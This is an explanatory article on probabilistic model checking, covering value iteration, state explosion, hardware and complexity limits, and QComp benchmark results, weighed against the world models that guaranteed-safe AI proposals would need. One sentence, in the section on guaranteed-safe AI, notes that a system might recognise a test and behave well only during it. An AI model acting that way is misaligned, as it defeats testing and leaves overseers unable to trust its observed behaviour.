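# How large a model probabilistic model checkers can verify, and how far that is from the world models guaranteed-safe AI would need

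## What a probabilistic model checker does and why guaranteed-safe AI would need one

Probabilistic model checking computes, from a mathematical model of a system that behaves partly at random, how likely the system is to do something its designers want or fear. The computation covers every course events can take in the model, including the very rare ones, whereas a simulation samples only some of them. Researchers developed the first algorithms in the 1980s to prove randomised programs correct (programs that in effect flip coins), which had proved hard to do by hand. Engineers have since applied the method to network protocols, airbags, pacemakers and mobile robots (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, *Probabilistic Model Checking*, 2025). Established tools include PRISM and Storm.

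Some AI researchers now want probabilities of this kind for AI systems that act in the world, an approach they call guaranteed-safe AI. Whether they can get these probabilities depends a good deal on how large a model the checkers can verify.

### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a corridor two squares long, with an open staircase beside it. A model of this has four states: the robot is on the first square, on the second square, through the exit, or at the bottom of the stairs. A state is one complete assignment of values to all the model's variables, and here the only variable is the robot's position. From the first square, the robot reaches the second with probability 0.95 and falls down the stairs with probability 0.05. From the second, it goes through the exit with probability 0.9 and falls with probability 0.1.

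This is a Markov chain, a model in which each state moves to the next with fixed probabilities and no choices. The probability of ever entering a given set of states is a reachability probability. For the bottom of the stairs, it is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145.

Suppose the robot can also creep across the second square instead of striding. If it creeps, it has a 0.8 probability of spinning its wheels and staying where it is, a 0.16 probability of getting out, and a 0.04 probability of slipping down the stairs. Adding this choice turns the Markov chain into a Markov decision process (MDP). In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) define an MDP by a finite set of states, an initial state, a finite set of actions, and a function that gives a probability distribution over next states for each state and each action available there. A Markov chain is an MDP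 with only one choice in each state.

The model assigns no probability to the choice between striding and creeping. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism. If the robot's designer makes the choice, the designer can pick whichever is safer. If a passer-by with a remote control makes it, and nobody knows how that person will behave, a guarantee has to hold for every way of choosing. So an MDP has a minimum and a maximum failure probability rather than a single one. Storm stops with an error message if a user asks for a probability on an MDP without specifying which of the two to compute.

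Creeping has a lower risk per attempt, 4% against 10%, but the robot needs five attempts on average to leave the square, which brings the total risk to 20%.

The standard algorithm, value iteration, finds this out mechanically. It gives the bottom of the stairs the value 1 and every other state the value 0. Then it updates each state's value, over and over, from the values of its successors:

new value of s = the largest, over all actions a, of Σ P(s, a, s′) × old value of s′

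Here P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. After n rounds, a state's value is the highest probability of falling within n steps.

| Round | First square | Second square | Riskier choice on the second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | stride |
| 2 | 0.145 | 0.12 | creep |
| 3 | 0.164 | 0.136 | creep |
| 4 | 0.1792 | 0.1488 | creep |
| 10 | 0.2241 | 0.1866 | creep |
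| limit | 0.24 | 0.2 | creep |

In round 2 creeping becomes better than striding, because its value rises to 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12. From then on the values approach 0.24 and 0.2 but never reach them. The first square's value needs 54 rounds to come within a millionth of its limit. Other methods exist, such as linear programming, but Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, report that the tools mostly use value iteration because it is faster and scales better.

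These values approach the true ones from below, so at any given round they understate the risk. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) points out that until about a decade earlier, the popular checkers had no sound rule for when to stop and could halt while still far from the right answer. In the corridor example, once creeping has taken over, the error remaining after each round is four times the change that round made. If the wheels spun 999 times in 1,000, the error would be 999 times the change, so a tool that stopped when the values barely changed could be badly wrong.

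Brázdil and colleagues, and another group independently, found the remedy, which is to add a second set of values that starts at 1 and comes down. The tool stops when the upper and lower values are close enough. The upper value is then a sound bound, meaning that the true probability, according to the model, cannot exceed it. If the passer-by could also order the robot to wait on the second square forever, the upper value there would stay at 1, so the checker has to detect such loops and deal with them first. The number of rounds depends little on the size of the model. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) includes a small Markov chain on which the two-sided method takes 682 rounds to reach a precision of one millionth, and a refined version takes one.

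### From a short program to billions of states

Nobody types in the states one by one. Users write a short program, and the tool expands it. In PRISM's modelling language the corridor looks like this:

```
mdp
module robot
  x : [1..4] init 1;  // 3 = exit, 4 = bottom of the stairs
  [] x=1 -> 0.95:(x'=2) + 0.05:(x'=4);
  [] x=2 -> 0.9:(x'=3) + 0.1:(x'=4);               // stride
  [] x=2 -> 0.8:(x'=2) + 0.16:(x'=3) + 0.04:(x'=4); // creep
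  [] x>2 -> (x'=x);
endmodule
```

With the query `Pmax=? [F x=4]`, the user asks for the maximum probability of eventually reaching the bottom of the stairs. The tool starts from the initial state, follows every command that applies, and continues until it finds no new states. It often finds far fewer states than the variables would allow. For example, a program in Storm's documentation simulates a six-sided die with coin flips, using one variable with eight values and another with seven. That makes 56 combinations, of which only 13 can occur.

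State explosion is the exponential growth in a model's number of states as variables or parallel components are added. In PRISM, one more line, `module robot2 = robot [x=y] endmodule`, adds a second four-state robot, giving the model 4 × 4 = 16 states. Ten robots give about a million states, and twenty give 1.1 trillion, from a program of under thirty lines. Similarly, n yes-or-no variables allow 2ⁿ states, so 30 variables allow about a billion, and 300 allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

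Real models behave in much the same way. PRISM's case study of a protocol by Aspnes and Herlihy has several computers agree on a coin flip by pushing a shared counter up or down. Each computer has two variables of its own, which together have eight possible combinations of values. The model has 272 states with two computers, 22,656 with four, about 1.26 million with six, about 61 million with eight and about 2.76 billion with ten. Doubling the distance between the counter's end points increases the ten-computer model from 2.76 to 5.18 billion states. Adding interacting parts therefore enlarges a model much more than extending a variable's range does.

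### What counts as a large model

A checker can store a model in two ways. An explicit engine stores each state and each transition (a possible move from one state to another) separately, so its time and memory use grow predictably with the model. A symbolic engine stores whole sets of states and tables of probabilities as decision diagrams, which are branching graphs that test one variable at a time and merge any branches that continue identically. Merging saves an enormous amount of space when the model is regular, with many similar components and few distinct probabilities, but may save nothing when it is irregular. PRISM's *Computation engines* page recommends the explicit engine for unstructured models. It says the fully symbolic engine can handle "extremely large models, as long as they are structured and regular", but that its time and memory use are much harder to predict. Storm's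 *Engines* page gives similar advice and adds that numerical computation tends to be slower on decision diagrams.

A model's size can be measured in states, transitions, variables or decision diagram nodes, and a model that is very large by one measure can be small by another.

| Model | States | Transitions | Diagram nodes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's board game | 22,469 | 44,954 | 946 | Volk and colleagues |
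| Mutual exclusion, 3 processes | 2,368 | 8,272 | 1,632 or 10,317 | Kwiatkowska and colleagues |
| Mutual exclusion, 10 processes | 44 billion | 441 billion | 90,197 | Kwiatkowska and colleagues |

*Verifying Randomized Distributed Algorithms with PRISM* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2000) reports the figures for mutual exclusion, a protocol that keeps two programs from using the same resource at once. Going from three processes to ten multiplies the states by almost 19 million and the nodes by about 55. The three-process model has two node counts because the size of a diagram depends on the order in which it tests the variables. In *Advances in Symbolic Probabilistic Model Checking with PRISM* (2016), Klein, Baier and colleagues cut one diagram from 1,478,511 nodes to 96,718 by reordering alone. Compression can also fail. In PRISM's case study of Byzantine agreement, where computers must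 agree although some of them may be faulty, a model with 16,468 states needs a diagram of 17,856 nodes.

Computing with a diagram can be slow even when the diagram is small. In 2000, Kwiatkowska and colleagues could build models of up to 10³⁰ states in seconds and quickly check whether something happens with probability 1, but computing other probabilities was considerably slower on diagrams than on explicit tables. When a paper reports a very large model, the tool may have only built it, without computing a probability on it.

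### Where guaranteed-safe AI comes in

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing cannot give enough confidence in powerful AI systems, because testers can miss failures and a system might recognise a test and behave well only during it. They propose giving AI systems quantitative guarantees built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a proof or a bound showing that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. In the corridor example, the PRISM program is the world model, "the robot falls with probability at most 0.25" could be the specification, and the model checker is the verifier. The robot meets this specification, with a falling probability of 0.24. If the limit were 0.2, the robot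 would fail unless the designer removed the creeping option from the remote control.

The proposal for guaranteed-safe AI closely matches probabilistic model checking. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest writing specifications as conditions on reachability probabilities, or in PCTL, a logic for statements about the probability of events over time that model checkers already accept. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable, and propose modelling people's behaviour as nondeterministic, like that of the passer-by above. On their scale of verifiers from 0 to 10, one that gives a sound bound on the probability of failure is at level 9, and they want at least level 8 for strong guarantees.

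They would also accept a mathematical proof found without a model checker, and they hope AI will help find such proofs. But any verifier that delivers a level 9 bound has to work out, as PRISM does for the corridor, how bad things can get over every course of events and every choice the model leaves open. It would have to do this for systems such as a household robot or a medical adviser, using a world model detailed enough to express the harms in question.

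PRISM's developers tell users to expect to handle 10 to 100 million states on a typical PC with the default engine, and mention some case studies with 10 to 100 billion states using the symbolic engine. A model of twenty robots in a corridor exceeds those figures, counting every state individually. The remaining questions are how much larger the biggest verified models have been and how large the world models would have to be. If the world models would have to be much larger than the biggest verified models, verifying them would require a smaller model whose bounds carry over to the larger one, a way of checking the parts separately, sampling, or certificates that prove a bound without a list of the states.

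## Theory: how memory, time and precision limit the number of states

An explicit engine stores every state, so a computer's memory limits how many states it can handle. Time also limits the number, because value iteration goes through all the stored states in every round. Both limits rise in proportion to the hardware's memory and speed, but each added yes-or-no variable can double the number of states.

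### Memory

Hartmanns and Hermanns (2015), in *Explicit Model Checking of Very Large MDP using Partitioning and Secondary Storage*, describe how their checker, mcsta, stores an MDP in memory. Each state takes 12 bytes, which hold its number of choices, where the records of those choices begin, and whether it is a target. Each choice takes 8 bytes. Each possible outcome of a choice takes 24 bytes, which hold its probability, a reward value (used to calculate expected costs) and the state it leads to.

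Suppose every state has one choice with two possible outcomes, like the first square of the corridor. Each state's record then takes 12 + 8 + 2 × 24 = 68 bytes. Value iteration also needs the state's current value, an 8-byte number, so the total is 76 bytes per state, or 76 GB for a billion states.

| Memory | States at 76 bytes each | Yes-or-no variables | Variables if only the values take space |
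|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB (a laptop) | 105 million | 26 | 29 |
| 76 GB | 1 billion | 29 | 33 |
| 24 TB (a very large server) | 316 billion | 38 | 41 |
| 1 exabyte (a million TB) | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 53 | 56 |

The last column applies to engines like PRISM's hybrid one, which compresses the model into a decision diagram but keeps a separate value for each state. Even if the diagram took no space, compression would make room for only three or four more variables. Each doubling of memory makes room for one more, so going from the laptop to the exabyte, which multiplies the memory by 125 million, adds 27.

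The figure of 76 bytes per state is on the low side. In one of Hartmanns and Hermanns' runs, a model with 37.4 million states needed a peak of 7.3 GB, about 195 bytes per state. One reason is that a tool building a model also has to store the variables' values, so that it can recognise states it has already found. Nondeterminism also takes memory. A state with ten choices instead of one, each with two outcomes, needs 580 bytes, so the largest model that fits in the same memory has three fewer variables. World models that leave people's behaviour open would have many such states.

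Disks are larger than memory, and a tool that reads its data strictly in order can omit most of the pointers. On disk, Hartmanns and Hermanns use only 2 bytes for a state, 1 for a choice and at most 25 for an outcome, and compression makes the files up to 10 times smaller. Their largest model, with 3.5 billion states, fitted into 30 GB, or less than 9 bytes per state. But a tenfold saving makes room for only about three more yes-or-no variables. At 9 bytes per state, a model with 100 such variables would need about 11 trillion exabytes if every combination of their values can occur.

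### Time

A round of value iteration takes one multiplication per outcome, so a billion states with two outcomes each require two billion multiplications, which is not many for a modern processor. Fetching the data takes longer. If the memory delivers 100 GB per second, a round takes 0.76 seconds for a billion states and four minutes for a full 24 TB server. For an exabyte it would take 116 days, unless thousands of machines shared the work. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the tool reads the data in order, but the values of successors are scattered across memory. Hard disks are so slow at scattered reads that Hartmanns and Hermanns split the states into partitions and load one partition at a time, together with the values of the partitions it leads to.

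The number of rounds depends on how slowly the model settles. The corridor needed only 54 rounds to come within a millionth of the true risk, because one creeping attempt in five gets the robot off the second square. If only one attempt in 1,000 did, and the robot were still four times as likely to get out as to slip down the stairs, the true risk would still be 0.24, but the computation would need about 11,500 rounds. At one attempt in ten million, it would need about 115 million. For a billion-state model containing a loop like this, 11,500 rounds would take 2.4 hours and 115 million would take 2.8 years. A tool could remove a loop on a single state with a line of algebra, but loops that run through millions of states cause the same delay.

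Even a very small model can be slow to check. A model of flipping a coin until it lands heads twenty times in a row has only 21 states, one for each length of the current run. The probability of eventually succeeding is 1, but success takes 2.1 million flips on average, and value iteration needs about 29 million rounds to get within a millionth of that probability.

Two of Hartmanns and Hermanns' disk-based runs show the effect in realistic models:

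| Model | States | Building the model | Computing the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless network protocol | 2.19 billion | 503 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Shared coin, 8 computers | 168.5 million | 34 minutes | 660 minutes |

The second model is Aspnes and Herlihy's shared coin protocol, in which computers randomly move a shared counter up or down. The run computed two probabilities for this model and one for the wireless protocol. Per state and per probability, the shared coin protocol took about 140 times as long as the wireless protocol, because the number of steps a random walk needs grows with the square of the distance it has to cover. Tripling the distance between the counter's end points multiplied the number of states by 2.8 and the computing time by 6.3. The next larger version had 195 million states, and its run reached the 12-hour limit.

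Value iteration gives correct results whatever order it updates the states in, so tools can choose an order that needs fewer rounds. In a model without loops, a tool can start at the end, work backwards and finish in a single pass. In other models, it can treat each group of states that lie on common loops separately, starting with the last group, so that only the groups that converge slowly need many rounds.

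### Precision

The slow corridor also shows how ordinary value iteration can stop too early. The usual rule is to stop once no value changes by more than a small fraction of itself, as Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues describe in *On Correctness, Precision, and Performance in Quantitative Verification*, a report on a 2020 tool competition. PRISM's default fraction is one millionth. In the corridor where one attempt in ten million succeeds, the value of the first square is 0.145 after two rounds. From then on, creeping raises the value of the second square by only about a ten-millionth of itself per round. The tool therefore stops in round 3 and reports a risk of 0.145, when the true risk is 0.24. If the specification allowed a risk of at most 0.2, the tool would approve a robot that violates it.

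Sound methods keep a second set of values, which raises memory use from 76 to 84 bytes per state and roughly doubles the arithmetic in each round. These increases are modest compared with the extra rounds the tool must run because it can no longer stop early. In the slow corridor, the upper and lower values need more than 130 million rounds to come within a millionth of each other.

Newer methods find upper values faster. Optimistic value iteration, for example, runs the ordinary algorithm first, guesses upper values slightly above the result, and then updates the guess once. If no value rises, the guess is a valid upper bound. Otherwise, the tool has to continue and guess again. Before these methods spread, competitions favoured the ordinary, unsound algorithm. Budde and colleagues write that in the 2019 contest, tools with only the slower, guaranteed algorithms were "essentially penalised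 for producing correct results". The 2020 contest had separate tracks for different strengths of guarantee.

Rounding is another source of error. Even the sound methods normally use floating-point numbers, which keep about 16 digits, and small errors can accumulate over many rounds. A bound that is sound in theory can therefore be wrong in practice because of rounding. Exact fractions would solve this, but they need more digits as the calculation continues. In the slow corridor, every round adds seven decimal places, so a value has seven million digits after a million rounds. Some exact algorithms avoid such long iterations, but Budde and colleagues describe them as usually much slower and less able to handle large models.

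### The worst case

A better algorithm might need far less time than value iteration, but complexity theory gives limits that apply to every algorithm. These limits depend heavily on whether the input is a list of states or a program.

If the input is a list, the problem is polynomial, meaning that the time grows at most like a fixed power of the number of states. Once someone has fixed the choices, an MDP becomes a Markov chain, as *Efficient computation of exact solutions for quantitative model checking* (2012) spells out, and the probabilities in a Markov chain are the solution of a system of linear equations. Trying every combination of choices would take exponential time, but linear programming (finding the smallest or largest value of a linear expression under linear constraints) avoids this. For the original corridor, with x₁ and x₂ as the risks from the first and second squares, the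 task is:

minimise x₁ + x₂ subject to

x₁ ≥ 0.05 + 0.95x₂

x₂ ≥ 0.1 (stride)

x₂ ≥ 0.04 + 0.8x₂ (creep)

The last constraint simplifies to x₂ ≥ 0.2, and the first then gives x₁ ≥ 0.24. There is one unknown per state and one constraint per choice. Even a polynomial-time method can take too long on a large model. Solving a billion linear equations by textbook elimination takes around 10²⁷ operations, or about 30 years on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ per second. Elimination is often much faster on real models because most entries are zero, but tools prefer value iteration because of how elimination's running time grows.

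In practice, though, the input is a program that describes the MDP. *Computational Approaches for Stochastic Shortest Path on Succinct MDPs* (2018) calls such an MDP succinct. The reachability problem for succinct MDPs is EXPTIME-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in time exponential in a polynomial of the input's length. A tool can solve it within that time by expanding the program into at most exponentially many states and then solving the linear program.

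Chess helps to explain why it is so hard. Take chess on a board of n × n squares, with one variable per square. A short program can turn it into an MDP in which a controller chooses White's moves and coin flips choose Black's. Whenever White wins, a new game starts from the same position. If White loses, or has not won after more moves than there are possible positions, the program enters a failure state. (A counter of about four yes-or-no variables per square is enough to keep track of the moves.)

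If White can force a win from this position, White can win every game, so the minimum probability of failure is 0. If White cannot, Black's random moves are certain to be the right ones in some game over endless play, so the probability of failure is 1 whatever White does. A checker that could only tell 0 from 1 could therefore decide whether White can force a win at chess on boards of any size, a problem that theorists proved EXPTIME-complete in 1981. This means that even a rough estimate of the minimum probability is hard to compute. A slightly longer construction gives the same result for the maximum probability.

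This lower bound depends on no unproved assumption. It follows from the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that computers can solve more problems when they have sufficiently more time. F. C. Hennie and Richard Stearns proved the tightest known version, according to Computational Complexity's *Richard Stearns (1936-2026)* (2026). The theorem implies that some problems in EXPTIME have no polynomial-time algorithm, so no EXPTIME-complete problem has one. Therefore, no checker can handle every MDP program in time polynomial in the program's length.

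For Markov chains, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the input's length. An ordinary program with limited memory is already a Markov chain in which every probability is 1, and deciding whether it ever reaches a given line is just as hard. A checker can solve the linear equations in polynomial memory if it recomputes each entry whenever it needs it, instead of storing it. In principle, memory therefore need not limit the size of a Markov chain, but the recomputing takes so long that the method is useless in practice.

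The lower bound for chains rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if PSPACE contains problems that cannot be solved in polynomial time. This would follow from P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. P versus NP was still open in December 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

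Deadlines can make even a listed model hard to check. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (2018) proves that reachability within a limited number of steps is EXPTIME-complete for MDPs. The difficulty is that a number with few digits can represent a very large number of steps. Ten years in one-second steps, for example, is 315,360,000 steps, which takes only nine digits to write. Value iteration takes one round per step, and the theorem rules out any algorithm whose running time is always polynomial in the number of states and digits.

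### Two results from 2026

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes time exponential in n. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of formula with n true-or-false variables can be satisfied. The EXPTIME lower bound does not depend on this hypothesis. The refutation does not speed up every problem in NP either, and Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes any input that fits in a computer. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also counts the satisfying assignments, which is closer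 to computing a probability. But a formula that describes a run of a program needs new variables for every step, and over a long run these would cancel the saving.

In November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the number of operations in earlier polynomial methods grew with the number of digits in the input. In the new algorithm, it depends only on the number of unknowns and constraints. A model checker still needs one unknown per state, so 30 yes-or-no variables can still mean a billion unknowns. Kalai's *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026) lists another result, a polynomial-time algorithm for games of chance in which two opponents both see everything. Such games are MDPs in which a controller and an adversary both make choices, which would suit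 an AI acting among unpredictable people. But this algorithm has the same limitation, because its running time is polynomial in the number of listed positions.

### What the worst case leaves open

A worst-case bound guarantees that some programs are hard, but the programs engineers write may be much easier. Twenty robots that each cross their own corridor form a model with 1.1 trillion states. Solving the four-state model for one robot is enough to calculate the maximum probability that at least one of the twenty falls, which is 1 − 0.76²⁰, or about 0.996. If the robots share a corridor and can block each other, this multiplication is no longer valid, and the difficulty depends on how much they interact.

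Hartmanns and Hermanns' measurements show that a symbolic engine's performance depends heavily on the model. On the shared-coin model, with 168.5 million states, PRISM's fully symbolic engine took 39 minutes and used 0.4 GB of memory. Storing the same model at 76 bytes per state would take 12.8 GB, and mcsta, which used the disk, took more than eleven hours. On the wireless protocol, with 1.2 billion states, the symbolic engine failed to finish within 12 hours, while mcsta finished in five.

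Symbolic computation can be slow even on a regular model, because the engine has to store the values as well as the model. A decision diagram saves space on the values only where many states share the same value. Value iteration can give almost every state a different value, even when all the model's probabilities are 0.5 or 1, and the diagram of values may then grow nearly as large as a plain list.

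## Tool competitions: the QComp benchmarks and their sizes

Since 2019, developers of probabilistic model checkers have compared their tools in a competition called QComp. Worst-case theory doesn't show how hard realistic models are to check. QComp provides the broadest measurements of this, because every tool runs on the same models and the same computer.

### One hundred instances on a modest computer

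QComp takes its problems from the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, a public collection that held 78 models in 2020. The models describe randomised protocols, biological processes, planning problems and fault trees (diagrams of how component failures combine to make a system fail), among other things. Many have parameters, such as the number of computers in a protocol, so the same model can be small or very large. QComp uses "instance" to mean a model with fixed parameter values and a single question about it.

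*The 2019 Comparison of Tools for the Analysis of Quantitative Formal Models*, by Hahn, Hartmanns and colleagues, describes how the organisers chose the competition's 100 instances. Each participant submitted a wishlist of challenging instances, and the organisers favoured models that several participants had requested. Fifty-four instances are discrete-time Markov chains or MDPs, like the corridor, and 46 have continuous time. The tool has to compute the probability of reaching certain states in 62 instances, and expected costs or long-run averages in the rest.

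Nine tools entered, of which five were general-purpose: the model checkers PRISM, Storm, mcsta and ePMC, and a simulator called modes. The other four specialised in narrower problems. Each tool had 30 minutes per instance on a desktop computer with 12 GB of memory and a processor from 2008. Hahn and colleagues chose a weak machine to make differences in speed easier to see and to expose tools that needed a lot of memory. The 2020 contest also had nine entrants and used the same instances and machine. Neither contest ranked the tools, and QComp's page for 2020 rules out any overall score.

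The two reports give running times rather than state counts, but the 12 GB memory limit roughly indicates how large a model an explicit engine could handle. At 76 to 195 bytes per state, 12 GB holds between 62 million and 158 million states. A tool that moves data to disk could handle more.

In 2019, all four general-purpose model checkers could read 43 of the instances. With default settings, PRISM solved 39 of these, Storm 37, mcsta 31 and ePMC 28. The developers could also choose settings for each instance, which raised PRISM's total to 41 and Storm's to 43. Changing Storm's engine therefore helped more than switching to PRISM would have. But the developers could find the best engine only by trying them all beforehand, and Hahn and colleagues point out that ordinary users can't be expected to do this.

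### Where Storm ran out of memory or time

Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020), in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, ran Storm in seven configurations on 96 of the same 100 instances. They left out the four with continuous clocks, which Storm's benchmark page lists as incompatible with the tool. They used four cores of a faster processor, with 12 GB of memory and 1,800 seconds per instance.

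| Configuration | Solved | Not supported | Out of time | Out of memory | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 73 | 0 | 3 | 16 | 4 |
| Hybrid (builds a diagram, computes on a table) | 67 | 11 | 5 | 11 | 2 |
| Fully symbolic | 40 | 42 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Symbolic, merging equivalent states first | 59 | 7 | 8 | 20 | 2 |
| Explicit with sound bounds | 73 | 0 | 3 | 18 | 2 |
| Explicit with exact fractions | 43 | 14 | 12 | 27 | 0 |
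| Automatic choice | 84 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 2 |

With the explicit engine, Storm ran out of memory about five times as often as it ran out of time. Decision diagrams helped with many of the instances that ran out of memory, and choosing the engine automatically reduced memory failures from 16 to 7. The fully symbolic engine solved few instances mainly because it did not support 42 of them. It solved 74% of the 54 it supported, while the explicit engine solved 76% of all 96.

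Between them, the seven configurations solved 87 of the 96 instances. Other tools might be able to solve the remaining nine. In the 2019 contest, PRISM and modes each solved several instances that no other tool did. The contest reports do not list the instances that every tool failed to solve.

The figure of 84 for the automatic choice is probably optimistic, because Storm's developers trained the decision tree that makes the choice on QComp's own instances. The tree is small and uses features such as the number of parallel components. The developers limited it to four settings to keep it from fitting those instances too closely, but it could still select a poor setting for an unfamiliar model.

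### What stronger guarantees cost

For the separate tracks of the 2020 contest, Budde and colleagues describe five levels of guarantee:

| Track | Largest relative error | Strength of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | Always, using exact fractions |
| Floating-point correct | 10⁻¹⁴ | The method is exact except for rounding |
| ε-correct | One millionth | Always, as sound value iteration methods provide |
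| Probably ε-correct | 5% | With 95% probability |
| Often ε-correct | 0.1% | None |

A sixth track gave every tool ten minutes to get as close to the true value as it could. It was useless for comparing accuracy because the model checkers found precise answers to almost all the instances in that time.

Tools solved about as many instances with sound bounds as without them. In the ε-correct track, Storm solved 42 of the 43 instances that PRISM, mcsta and Storm all supported, PRISM solved 36 and mcsta 33. In the track without guarantees, on a similar group of 41 instances, Storm solved 41, PRISM 38 and mcsta 30. In Storm's own evaluation, the explicit engine solved 73 instances with or without sound bounds, with two more memory failures and two fewer wrong results in the sound version. However, Hensel and colleagues set the sound version's accuracy to only one in a thousand, while the ordinary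 version kept going until the values changed by less than one in a million per round. A stricter accuracy requirement would have taken more time.

Exact answers take much more computation. Storm was the only entrant in the exact track, and in Storm's own evaluation, using exact fractions cut the number of solved instances from 73 to 43. Fourteen of the lost instances involve questions that the exact method does not support, but memory failures also rose from 16 to 27.

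The floating-point track shows that a result can look precise and still be wrong. In this track, mcsta used ordinary value iteration and ran it until the values stopped changing. On the 67 instances that both mcsta and Storm supported, mcsta gave 44 correct results and Storm gave 45, but mcsta also gave nine wrong results, compared with Storm's three. On several models with loops, the values stopped changing only because the remaining changes were too small for floating-point numbers to record.

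For simulation, the required accuracy matters most. The simulator modes solved 27 of the 36 Markov chain instances when errors of up to 5% were allowed, but only 19 when the limit was 0.1%. Making the error 50 times smaller takes about 2,500 times as many simulated runs.

### QComp 2023: models closer to an AI agent's situation

The 2023 edition turned to problems for which tool support is "in its infancy", according to *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024). It had 19 tools and ten categories, only six of which included experiments.

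One category tested building the complete list of states from a model's description. The organisers started with 229 discrete-time instances from the benchmark set and used a 16-core computer with 128 GB of memory. On 25 instances, every tool either failed to finish within 30 minutes or did not support the model. Of the other 204, Storm's explicit engine built 202 and mcsta's built 194. The single-core engines were mostly similar in speed. An experimental engine in Momba, a modelling library, used all 16 cores and ran on average 9.1 times as fast as its single-core version. If memory allows, that speed-up is enough to handle about three more yes-or-no variables in the same time.

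The same tests revealed large differences in the memory needed per state. Storm packs the variables' values into as few bits as possible, so 100 yes-or-no variables need 13 bytes. Momba's original engine uses at least 16 bytes per variable, so the same state needs at least 1,600 bytes. In a case like this, compact storage can fit about a hundred times as many states into memory. That is enough for six or seven more yes-or-no variables, since each one can double the number of states. The tools only built models in this category and did not compute any probabilities.

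In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), unlike an ordinary MDP, whoever makes the choices may not see the complete state. For example, a delivery robot's sensors might not distinguish the first square of the corridor from the second, so the robot would have to decide from its observations so far. The best decision can depend on the whole history of observations. No algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether the best achievable probability exceeds a given threshold, however much time it has.

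PRISM and Storm therefore compute approximate bounds. The tools replace the state with a belief, which assigns a probability to each state the robot might be in. Since there are infinitely many beliefs, they compute values only for a grid of them, such as those in which every probability is a multiple of 1/11. For a robot that might be on any of 16 squares, this grid contains 7.7 million beliefs. For 100 squares, it contains about 4 × 10¹⁴.

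The organisers' examples were correspondingly small, and each tool had an hour and 32 GB of memory:

- On a grid world of length 4, PRISM could not finish with a resolution finer than 1/11.
- On a refuelling problem of length 10, Storm ran out of memory on its upper bound once the resolution was finer than 1/5.
- PAYNT, which searches directly for controllers with little memory, ran out of time on another grid of length 4 when it looked for controllers with more than five memory states.

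Andriushchenko and colleagues note that better settings usually improve such results, so the results do not show the tools' limits. Even so, the examples are many orders of magnitude smaller than the largest ordinary MDPs.

When an adversary makes the choices, a safety check can avoid the difficulty by assuming that the adversary sees everything. This assumption can only increase the maximum risk, so the upper bound remains sound, though it may be far too high to be useful. Hensel and colleagues give the example of the game Mastermind, in which a player who can see the secret code wins trivially.

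If the designer has already fixed the controller and it has a finite memory, combining it with the model removes the controller's choices and produces an ordinary Markov chain, or an MDP if other people can still make choices. The combined model is larger, since a controller with ten yes-or-no memory variables can multiply the number of states by 1,024.

Another category covered stochastic games, in which a controller and an opponent both make choices. The organisers tested turn-based games and limited each run to one core, 8 GB of memory and ten minutes. The table gives the best time of any tool, first with ordinary value iteration and then with a guaranteed error of at most one millionth.

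| Game | States | Without a guarantee | With a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe navigation | 17,052,941 | 111 s | Not solved |
| Investors, larger version | 14,569,251 | 63 s | Not solved |
| Investors, smaller version | 4,058,751 | 19 s | 153 s |
| Many separate loops | 75,002 | 99 s | Not solved |

The symbolic engine of PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, solved the three larger games fastest. Every explicit engine timed out on the largest. The largest game that any tool solved with a guarantee had about 4 million states, less than a quarter as many as the largest solved without one. Requiring a guarantee therefore reduced the size of game that tools could solve more in these tests than in the 2020 contest. Every method with a guarantee timed out on the game with many loops, even though it has a fiftieth as many states as the smaller investors game.

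Turn-based games are also easier to solve than games in which the players act at the same time, as a robot and a person usually do. In simultaneous games, the tool has to solve a separate optimisation problem for every state in every round.

**Uncertain probabilities.** Many probabilities in a model of people or machines are estimates from data. PRISM accepts ranges, such as a probability between 0.85 and 0.95, and computes the worst case over all values in those ranges. It was the only tool in this category, and the organisers measured no running times. They knew of no results for games that combine such ranges with incomplete information. A world model for a household robot might need ranges, incomplete information and other players.

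Designers may also want to know whether a system can be fast and safe at the same time. The organisers gave PRISM, Storm and ePMC 46 questions about whether any policy could meet given targets for several goals at once. The tools contradicted each other on 12 of them, although all three used the same basic method. The organisers kept these cases in the speed comparison because they could not easily find out which answer was right.

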